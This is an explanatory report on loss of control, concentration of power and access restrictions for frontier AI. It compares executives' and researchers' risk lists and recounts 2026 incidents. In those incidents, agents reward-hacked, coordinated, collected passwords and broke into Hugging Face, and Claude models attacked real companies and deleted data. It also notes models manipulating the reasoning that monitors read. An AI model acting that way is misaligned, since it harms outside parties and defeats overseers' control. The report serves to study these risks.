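# Loss of control, concentration of power, and the debate over restricting access to advanced AI

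## What are the two risks, and what does restricting access mean?

In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could gain enormous power through it. He said avoiding both means finding a "narrow middle path" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*).

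The first fear dates from the early years of computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field guided by more than 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In 2026 both fears became tied to the question of who may use frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI reserved one model for vetted security specialists. The US government ordered a rival developer, Anthropic, to cut foreign nationals off from its two most advanced models. Both measures are access restrictions, meaning limits on who may use a model, hold a copy of it, or use it for certain work. OpenAI's restriction was aimed at misuse, a third danger that is not one of Altman's two. As far as Anthropic could tell, the government's order had the same aim.

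### Loss of control, concentration of power and misuse

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against what people intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. The second condition is needed because AI systems already do things that nobody wanted (one early chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and expose them), but developers can still repair or withdraw them. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so a single model that its developer cannot dependably switch off would qualify.

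An AI system can come to act against its makers' intentions without anyone designing it to. In a small experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only as long as the coin stayed there. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and this agent was misaligned in a harmless way.

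The scenario document *AI 2027* describes a harmful loss of control, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak summarizes in his essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). A laboratory uses each AI model to help build and align the next. Each new model is more powerful than the last and possibly less trustworthy. The fourth is badly misaligned, and it deceives its developers so that the fifth turns out worse. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, cannot fully rule this out. He thinks it is less likely than he might have some years ago, and he expects warning signs. Some other experts find human extinction plausible, while others hold that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch it in time.

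People could also gradually hand over one decision after another to AI until they cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts this passive handover as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues treat it separately, mostly as a matter of human autonomy.

Concentration of power occurs when AI gives one person, company or government power that others can no longer check. Inequality alone does not meet this definition. Power today is very uneven, but rivals, voters and courts can still push back against most of those who hold it. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

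The same profile includes a fictional story of how that could end. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Fearing China, the government merges all American AI development under a secret council. Apex holds three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Three years later the president proposes to block a merger that would give one firm 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Those models all run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex, but most citizens have only weaker AI, which can't detect the bias. Only people with ties to the council or the big companies use the strongest tools.

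In that story the AI does exactly what its owners want. This is the main difference from loss of control, and it means perfect alignment would not help the citizens.

Finally, misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Suppose a small group wants to start an epidemic and can obtain the materials and equipment but doesn't know how to use them. A capable model could supply the missing steps. Barak thinks lack of information is more likely to be the obstacle for biological weapons than for other mass-casualty weapons. Cyberattacks are a more familiar form of misuse. For example, a criminal might use a model to find a flaw in the software of a hospital that cannot afford full-time security staff.

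These risks overlap. A government that turns AI on its opponents is misusing it and may also be moving toward unchecked power, and a person could in principle instruct an AI system to escape human control. But misuse is typically a worry about the many people who might get hold of a strong model, while concentration of power is a worry about the few who already have the best one.

### Models, weights and hosted services

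An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a modest amount of code that runs them. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and turns the result back into text.

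Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one costs almost nothing. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running the model is harder. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that just loading it at two bytes per weight takes at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each at the time. Storing each weight in one byte halves the memory needed and lowers the minimum to eight chips. Some much smaller models run on a personal computer.

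Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Most AI users instead rely on a hosted service, which keeps the weights on servers run by the developer or a partner and sends users only the answers to their requests. Software firms connect their products to the same servers through an API, an interface for programs. Because every request passes through the operator's machines, the operator can record it, refuse it, or close the account.

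The operator can also switch the whole model off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. The company received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, none of whom had their own copy of either model.

A developer cannot shut off downloaded copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, because each copy works without further contact with the developer. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people share models and code, can take down a model's page. This stops casual users but does not affect copies on private disks or copies uploaded elsewhere. For the same reason, the developer cannot force a repair on anyone who prefers the old version.

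Anyone who has a model's weights can also undo its safeguards by fine-tuning it, a short additional round of training on chosen examples. This can teach the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Developers have tried to make their models resist this, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that no existing method gives reliable assurance.

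Outsiders can use a closed model only through servers run by its developer or a partner, and the model stays closed only as long as its weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

### The range of access

That episode comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, who placed the releases of the previous five years on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Toward the open end more outsiders can examine a system, and the developer has less power to contain the risks. With the practices of 2026 filled in, the scale looks roughly like this:

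| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Change or stop anything | DeepMind's Gopher, when announced |
| Vetted partners | Organizations and researchers that the developer approves | Monitor, limit, revoke | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| Identity checks | People who verify who they are | Monitor, limit, revoke | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
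| General hosted access with blocked uses | Any customer, for most tasks | Monitor, limit, revoke | Anthropic's Fable 5, at launch |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Publish new versions | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | The same people, who also get training data and code | Publish new versions | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Internal deployment, in the top row, means that a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Even then, the company may use the model to write its code and help build its next model.

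One developer can offer several levels of access at once. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes three that were in place in April of that year. The general public used GPT-5.4 with safeguards that sometimes blocked security work. People who verified their identity were blocked less often. A small set of vetted security firms, organizations and researchers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with additional abilities such as analysing compiled software for malware without its source code. OpenAI considers who is asking as well as what they ask, because defenders and attackers looking for the same flaw type much the same request.

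AI companies often make monitoring a condition of access. Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI warned that customers who want none of their data stored might face limits on using its more permissive models.

A developer can also move along the scale over time. In 2019 OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms in between. It could have halted at any stage, but it could not have withdrawn a model it had already released. A developer can reverse any decision in the first four rows of the table, but not those in the last two. Asking people to apply before they download a model falls between these two groups. It puts up a barrier, as Solaiman notes, but the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass the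 weights on.

### Three meanings of "access"

In debates about AI, "access" can mean using a model, holding its weights, or being allowed to build on it or study it. Gaining one of these does not necessarily bring the others.

A company can let hundreds of millions of customers use a model through a hosted service without sharing its weights with anyone. Very few people can therefore control a very widely used model.

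People who hold a model's weights do not depend on its developer, but they may still be unable to use it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a model available, from access, which also requires hardware, skill and usable documentation. A university that downloads a large open-weight model but cannot pay for the chips to run it lacks access, even though the model has been released. For most people, a cheap hosted service is easier to use than downloaded weights.

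Building on a model or studying it depends on permission and information. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, but under a restrictive licence and without the training code, so outsiders can modify a Llama model but not reproduce it. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without giving them the weights. Studying a closed model is harder, since outsiders mostly see only its inputs and outputs. Asawa and Gonzalez (2026), in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, propose secure arrangements that would let trusted researchers examine the inside of a model. They object that the laboratories currently decide which researchers get access, what they may study and when their access ends.

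Writers on loss of control also use "access" to mean what an AI system itself can reach, such as the internet or a company's cloud computers. A model can be closed to nearly everyone outside the company and still have a great deal of access in this sense.

### Who can restrict access

The developer can restrict access most directly, since it trains the model and usually decides how to release it. It writes the terms of use, builds the filters and approves the partners.

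A government can overrule that decision. The Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so it also restricted internal use. Some researchers would give public bodies a permanent role. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes levels of access for learning, exploration and frontier work, with regulators rather than developers in charge.

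Cloud providers, which rent out the computers on which much AI runs, can also cut off customers, including states. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services to a unit of the Israeli military after a review found that the company's cloud and AI products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, the Associated Press (2025) reported. "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer," Microsoft's president Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Even if the decision was a good one, a company made it about a state's army on its own authority.

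Any such limit still leaves some people with access. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, there are good reasons to keep it from the general public, but the developer, its chosen partners and perhaps a government would still have it. Barak calls this trade-off "control vs. distribution" and wants restrictions to be narrow and based on measurable risks. Asawa and Gonzalez see the AI community splitting over it into a camp that fears what bad actors would do with powerful models and a camp that fears what a few companies would become if nobody else had them. The camps disagree about how much harm a given restriction prevents and how much unchecked power it gives to those who keep access.

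## How do AI developers classify catastrophic risk?

Altman named his two dangers in a post on X in mid-September 2026, after a week of warnings from within the industry. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies took the risks too lightly, and employees of several leading laboratories had then issued public warnings too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then urged companies to upgrade their most advanced models more slowly. Elon Musk and Altman both supported him, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026), a Chinese news report.

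Other people at the same companies divide the risks differently, and Altman had a different list a year earlier. The choice of list affects which restrictions on access look sensible.

### Altman's post

Altman's first concern was that people "could lose control of the future to AI". Scribner reported that he called this unacceptable and wrote that alignment and safety techniques need to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities". He also feared that one person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else. The "narrow middle path" lies between these outcomes. The News International's *‘AI could go very wrong’: Sam Altman reveals 2 major risks* (2026) quotes his two examples of leaving that path, in which one country or one laboratory ends up with too much power.

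Reducing the risk of losing control of AI can increase the risk of concentrating power, and vice versa. If governments let only one trusted laboratory build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, the laboratory could take its time over safety tests because it would have no rivals. But if it succeeded, it might become more powerful than any government. If dozens of laboratories and countries built superintelligence instead, none would dominate the rest, but each would have to keep its own systems under control, and one failure might be enough to cause disaster.

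Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* gives the fullest account of Altman's requests. Leading laboratories already had safety frameworks, documents that specify which tests and safeguards a stronger model requires. Altman argued that these dealt mainly with the release of finished models and that laboratories should now pay more attention to what happens during development. OpenAI had begun to write "safety cases" before major rounds of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

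A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks after the post, calls them an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Altman was also enthusiastic about independent auditors, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and hoped that laboratories would share standards for misalignment and monitoring. He welcomed federal safety rules but said that companies should act without waiting for them or for an antitrust exemption. He wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination. He also wrote that "pacing" did not mean "stopping".

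These measures are much better suited to loss of control than to concentration of power. A good safety case could show that a model is unlikely to escape its developer's control, but not whether the developer had become too powerful. A very capable model that passed every test would make its owner even more powerful.

Altman repeated the two dangers in an episode of the podcast *Figuring Out With Raj Shamani*, which TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* covered in November. He said people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control of the future to far more capable systems and be unable to get it back, or that one person, company or country could become "way too powerful". His description of loss of control sounded broader than in September because it also covers people who hand over control on purpose, without being overpowered. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing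 Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he went further at the end of November and called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people.

### How his list changed

Altman has warned about AI for more than a decade. In a 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (Platformer, *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*).

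At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, Sam Altman described three "scary categories" of AI risk. The first was a bad actor using AI to do harm, and the second was a rogue AI taking over the world. The third involves no intent to harm. AI becomes so embedded in society that people rely on it without really understanding what it is doing, and "the models kind of accidentally take over the world," Altman said. He imagined a US president who could do no better than follow the recommendations of a future ChatGPT. Following them might be the right decision every time, but society would have handed over much of its decision-making.

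Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a US think tank, described the event in an opinion column for The Washington Times (2025). By his account, Altman assured the audience that people were working to prevent the other two scenarios but gave no such assurance about dependence. Kendal suggested that dependence might already have begun. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had said that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion, and OpenAI was about to offer ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. Both examples show that governments use AI, but they don't establish dependence, since a prime minister can ignore a second opinion.

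Fourteen months later, Altman still listed loss of control but no longer listed the other two categories separately. He had replaced them with concentration of power, which was not one of his three categories in 2025.

OpenAI had by then made power a central theme of its statements. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) described two possible futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". Altman much preferred the second. The first of his five principles commits OpenAI to resisting the consolidation of power, partly by giving everyone access to AI and partly by ensuring that laboratories do not make the key decisions alone.

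The same document covers misuse under another principle, resilience. Altman thought extremely capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and he wanted defences that work against any pathogen. He also wanted to use strong models quickly to secure critical infrastructure and open-source software. He conceded that these aims could conflict with wide access, and that OpenAI might at some point "have to trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

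In June OpenAI went further and presented spreading power as a safety measure. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote, "We believe the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They argued that more of the world could then help build society's defences. They also wanted an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary. OpenAI's three goals were to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

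A personal AGI would let more people use AI, but OpenAI would still control it if people accessed it through a hosted service. The automated researcher could also widen the gap between OpenAI and everyone else, at least if the company kept the best version for internal use. Because OpenAI sells access to AI, it has a commercial interest in its own remedy for concentrated power. The remedy may still be right, but that interest is a reason to ask how much power customers would gain.

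### Amodei's five risks

Amodei had published a longer list in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and work ten times as fast as other people. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

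The adviser should first ask what the geniuses want, since they might be hostile. Amodei calls this danger autonomy risk, and it corresponds to loss of control. He takes it seriously because AI models have already behaved in strange ways, but he does not think it is inevitable. He thinks people who call it inevitable are mistaking a vague argument about incentives for proof.

If the geniuses follow orders, the danger depends on who gives them. A terrorist might use a few of them to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use all of them to seize power. Even if none of this happens, the geniuses could put large numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth. Finally, very fast progress could have indirect effects that are hard to foresee. For instance, AI systems might tell people what to do at every moment, which could lead to good lives without much freedom.

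Amodei separates destruction from the seizure of power because different people are likely to attempt them. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the main concern is the strongest actors and those closest to AI. Destruction can be much easier to cause than to prevent, so even weak actors, who are far more numerous, can manage it. Access restrictions work mainly against weak actors.

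Amodei also ranks the actors who might seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and then AI companies. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to include his own industry, but points out that these companies have the models, the expertise and daily contact with enormous numbers of users.

This ranking shows a disagreement that isn't apparent from Altman's short list. Altman warns against any one country gaining too much power, while Amodei wants democracies to match and outclass autocracies militarily, and thinks a democratic coalition with the predominant AI could contain them. Amodei also wants legal limits to stop democratic governments from using the same tools against their own citizens. Still, Altman's list could class a large American lead in AI as a danger, while Amodei could see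 it as part of the defence.

### Barak's and Pachocki's lists

Boaz Barak's July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* sorts bad scenarios into five families, which may overlap. Three are familiar: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and a few people taking over a democratic country. A separate family covers authoritarian countries coming to dominate democracies. Barak calls the last family a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine and nobody can point to a single cause.

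His example starts with job losses that people blame on AI. Public anger slows datacenter construction, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and restricts all new models, so that only the laboratories and national security agencies can use the best ones. Rumours spread about what those models can do. China stops releasing open models and begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

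Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will happen in a way like this. He compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. The example shows how a response to misuse could concentrate power and then help start a war, a connection that is easy to miss if developers plan for each risk separately. Because the example is invented, it does not show how likely such a chain of events is.

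Near the end of *An Alien Mind*, published about a week before Altman's post, Pachocki (2026) names three things that society has to secure. People must keep their agency and a sense that being human has value, even when AI can do most tasks. They must prevent extreme concentration of power when a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts. They must also stay in control of the future. The last two correspond to the two risks in Altman's post, and the first resembles the worry about dependence that Altman voiced in 2025.

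Pachocki also discusses cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, but he doubts that misuse will stay separate from loss of control. He argues that a very capable agent trained to do harm is likely to go beyond what its trainer intended and may behave far more maliciously. For example, if a criminal ordered an agent to shut down one company's network, the agent might spread to other companies, bargain with or blackmail people who could help it, and ignore the criminal's order to stop.

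The table shows how the lists compare.

| Danger | Altman, July 2025 | Altman, September 2026 | Amodei, January 2026 | Barak, July 2026 | Pachocki, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concentration of power | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Destructive misuse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economic disruption | No | No | Yes | Within concentration of power | No |
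| Gradual dependence on AI | Yes | No | Within indirect effects | No | As a loss of human agency |
| Dominance by an authoritarian state | No | Within concentration of power | Within seizing power | Yes | No |

### What the safety frameworks measure

AI companies do not test for every danger that their leaders name. Barak notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's frontier policy all deal with catastrophic misuse. They most often cover cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm. Typically the company defines a dangerous level of ability, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has.

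For example, Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 indicated that its models were nearing the point where they might help someone make a biological weapon. The company then added a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers that could help with this. Amodei writes that on some models the classifier accounts for almost 5% of the computing cost of answering customers, and he worries that competitors could save money by leaving theirs out.

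OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was also dealing with a security breach at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their task during an evaluation. It began to rewrite the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

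Loss of control is harder to measure. A tester can ask a model to find a flaw in a program and check the answer, but a misaligned model might behave well whenever it suspects a test. OpenAI has relied mostly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it down. The safety cases Altman described are an attempt to compile such evidence before training continues. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

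Barak does not list concentration of power among the dangers that the companies' frameworks typically consider. The tests that Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 would not cover it either. He wanted the law to require outside testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

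One practical reason to leave concentration of power out of model tests is that the danger depends on who can use the model. Suppose two companies build identical models, and one sells access to everyone while the other keeps its model for itself and a friendly government. The models would get the same scores, but the danger to everyone else would be very different. A threshold for concentration of power would have to depend on the company and its surroundings, for example how far its internal models are ahead of any that rivals, courts or journalists can use.

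Amodei would use law and corporate rules to guard against the seizure of power. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and give anyone facing government action the right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's. In his January essay, he suggested that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, though compliance would be hard to check.

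He would also limit the government's power to block models to the four tested risks and add protections against political favouritism. An official who could block any model for any reason could use that power to punish companies that displeased the president. Even a test for loss of control can therefore help concentrate power if the law behind it gives officials too much discretion.

Any fixed list can also direct effort away from the biggest risks. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly found that minor requirements can take up 95% of the work of complying with its own policy, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list.

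### Are two categories enough?

Altman's two risks, loss of control and concentration of power, both concern who governs the future. Most of humanity would lose its say in either case, to AI systems in the first and to a few people in the second. The longer lists have no such common theme.

Loss of control and concentration of power may be permanent. People usually recover from a bad government because it depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems could replace many of them. Amodei adds that whoever leads in AI can use it to build the next generation, which widens the lead and makes it hard for rivals to catch up. A misaligned AI that took over might keep its position in the same way. If the worst catastrophes are the irreversible ones, these two risks deserve special attention.

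Misuse is the most serious omission. Amodei thinks a biological attack with the help of AI could kill millions of people or more. Such an attack could happen without anyone taking over a government or any AI disobeying. A classification of catastrophes that leaves out millions of deaths is too narrow for deciding who should get access to a model, even if society would survive and could rebuild, or if misuse matters most when it leads to one of the other two dangers, as in Barak's scenario.

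Altman's list of two dangers also cannot explain OpenAI's own conduct. The company reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted specialists to limit misuse. Judged only by those two dangers, the decision has a drawback, since it gives a few organizations a stronger tool than everyone else, and no obvious benefit. The benefit is clear only if misuse also counts as a danger. Pachocki's point that misuse may turn into loss of control could partly justify restricting future agents, but it does not cover a criminal whose model does exactly as he asks.

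Economic disruption is harder to classify. Barak puts extreme inequality under concentration of power, but he doubts it could last in a working democracy, because voters who suffer would force the government to act. Amodei is less confident. He argues that democracy depends partly on the economy needing most people's work. If AI did that work, voters might keep their legal rights but lose much of their leverage. Mass unemployment would be painful either way, but whether it belongs on a list of catastrophes depends largely on whether elections could correct it, as Barak's argument suggests, or it could lead to unchecked power, as Amodei's suggests.

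Gradual dependence fits neither of Altman's categories well. His phrase about ceding control "intentionally or accidentally" seems meant to include it, but the president in his example gets good advice from a system that works as its makers intended, and the president could in principle stop listening. If loss of control requires AI systems to act against people's intentions, this example does not qualify. It could qualify later if the advice turned bad and no one in the government still knew how to manage without it. Kendal sees a different danger, that real power would pass to the handful of companies and engineers who train the president's adviser. Better alignment would not prevent that, and neither would wider access if everyone consulted the same model.

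## Does keeping a model from the public prevent loss of control?

A company that keeps a model from the public still trains it, tests it and often uses it on its own computers. The company can lose control of the model at any of these stages. In 2026 several AI models broke into other organizations' computers, and in most of the known cases the public could not yet use the model.

Limiting public access to a model can still reduce the risk of losing control of it, because fewer copies run in fewer places. It can also keep the model from people who might have found a fault in it.

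### How people could lose control

Reinforcement learning rewards AI agents for attempts that score well, but the score can be a poor substitute for what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. Newer models do it in more complicated ways. When OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software package, the agent obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

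Enough rewards of this kind could teach a model a general aim, such as getting a high score by any means. Developers might not notice the new aim, because it usually produces the behaviour they wanted. It can also lead to further aims, because a model that pursues a high score will do better with more computing power, more passwords and nobody to interrupt it. The model does not need to value power for its own sake to seek it. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly describe power-seeking as a sub-goal that an AI system adopts because it helps with an assigned task.

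A model with a bad aim does limited harm if it only writes text for a person to read. It can do more harm once it can run programs, use the internet or give work to other AI agents. Developers grant these powers to make the model useful.

Even then, people can usually step in. They lose control only if they don't notice what the model is doing, or notice too late to reverse it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, studies one form of this called a rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very robust against security measures. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially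 within months.

Developers could interrupt this sequence at any point, for example by correcting the reward or withholding the passwords. Keeping a model from the public limits where it can act and how many people give it tools, but doesn't change what it learned in training.

### Resistance and gradual handover

In the sequence above, an AI system resists correction. People could also become unable to correct AI that never resists them. For example, an electricity company might let an AI system balance its grid. If the system does this better than the engineers, the company might give it more to do and stop training new engineers. Ten years later, the managers could still switch the system off, and it would comply, but nobody on the staff could run the grid without it.

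A strict limit on public access would slow the handover of decisions to AI across society, since people cannot delegate to a model they cannot use. It would have much less effect inside the developer, whose staff may already rely on the model to write code and plan experiments.

Public access matters less when an AI system resists correction, because training creates the unwanted aim and the developer's own computers are often the first place the model can act on it.

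### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and at least some of these were impossible. Agents that got stuck began to look for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

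METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. The agents had misunderstood the scoring, and the effort did not improve their results.

OpenAI later found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced attempts to cheat, which became more common during the run. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Others recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to join.

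People were slow to understand what was happening. One OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

OpenAI could still stop the agents. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. The incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", therefore fell short of loss of control, but it included most of the steps that could lead to it.

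The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. A later Anthropic study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth. Each time, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

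Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

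Anthropic at first considered the three cases it knew about closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it carry on. Even the internal model's restraint may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

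Anthropic found no sign that a Claude model had pursued a goal beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. These cases are therefore better evidence that models will cause harm to finish a task than that they will try to escape control. Such harm could still be serious if the task were important enough and the model had enough authority.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. Their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse.

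### Were these models public?

Two more incidents became known that summer. On July 20, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a case from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and that the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

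| Model | Where the incident arose | Was the model public? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's pre-release testing | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's pre-release testing | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's pre-release testing | No |
| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic's internal testing | No |
| OpenAI's research model, which led the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's internal testing | No, and OpenAI never meant to release it |
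| GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part | OpenAI's internal testing | Yes, but customers used a version with more safeguards |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK government testing | Possibly, as Anthropic already had customers for it in June |

The OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) lists a similar incident at Meta, but it is unclear whether the public could use the model involved.

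No member of the public started any of the runs in the table, so a ban on public use would not have stopped them. GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to an exception. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) called it OpenAI's latest publicly available model, but the copies that joined the attack were running inside the company.

These copies also had fewer safeguards than the ones customers used. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, a model it sold to the public, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

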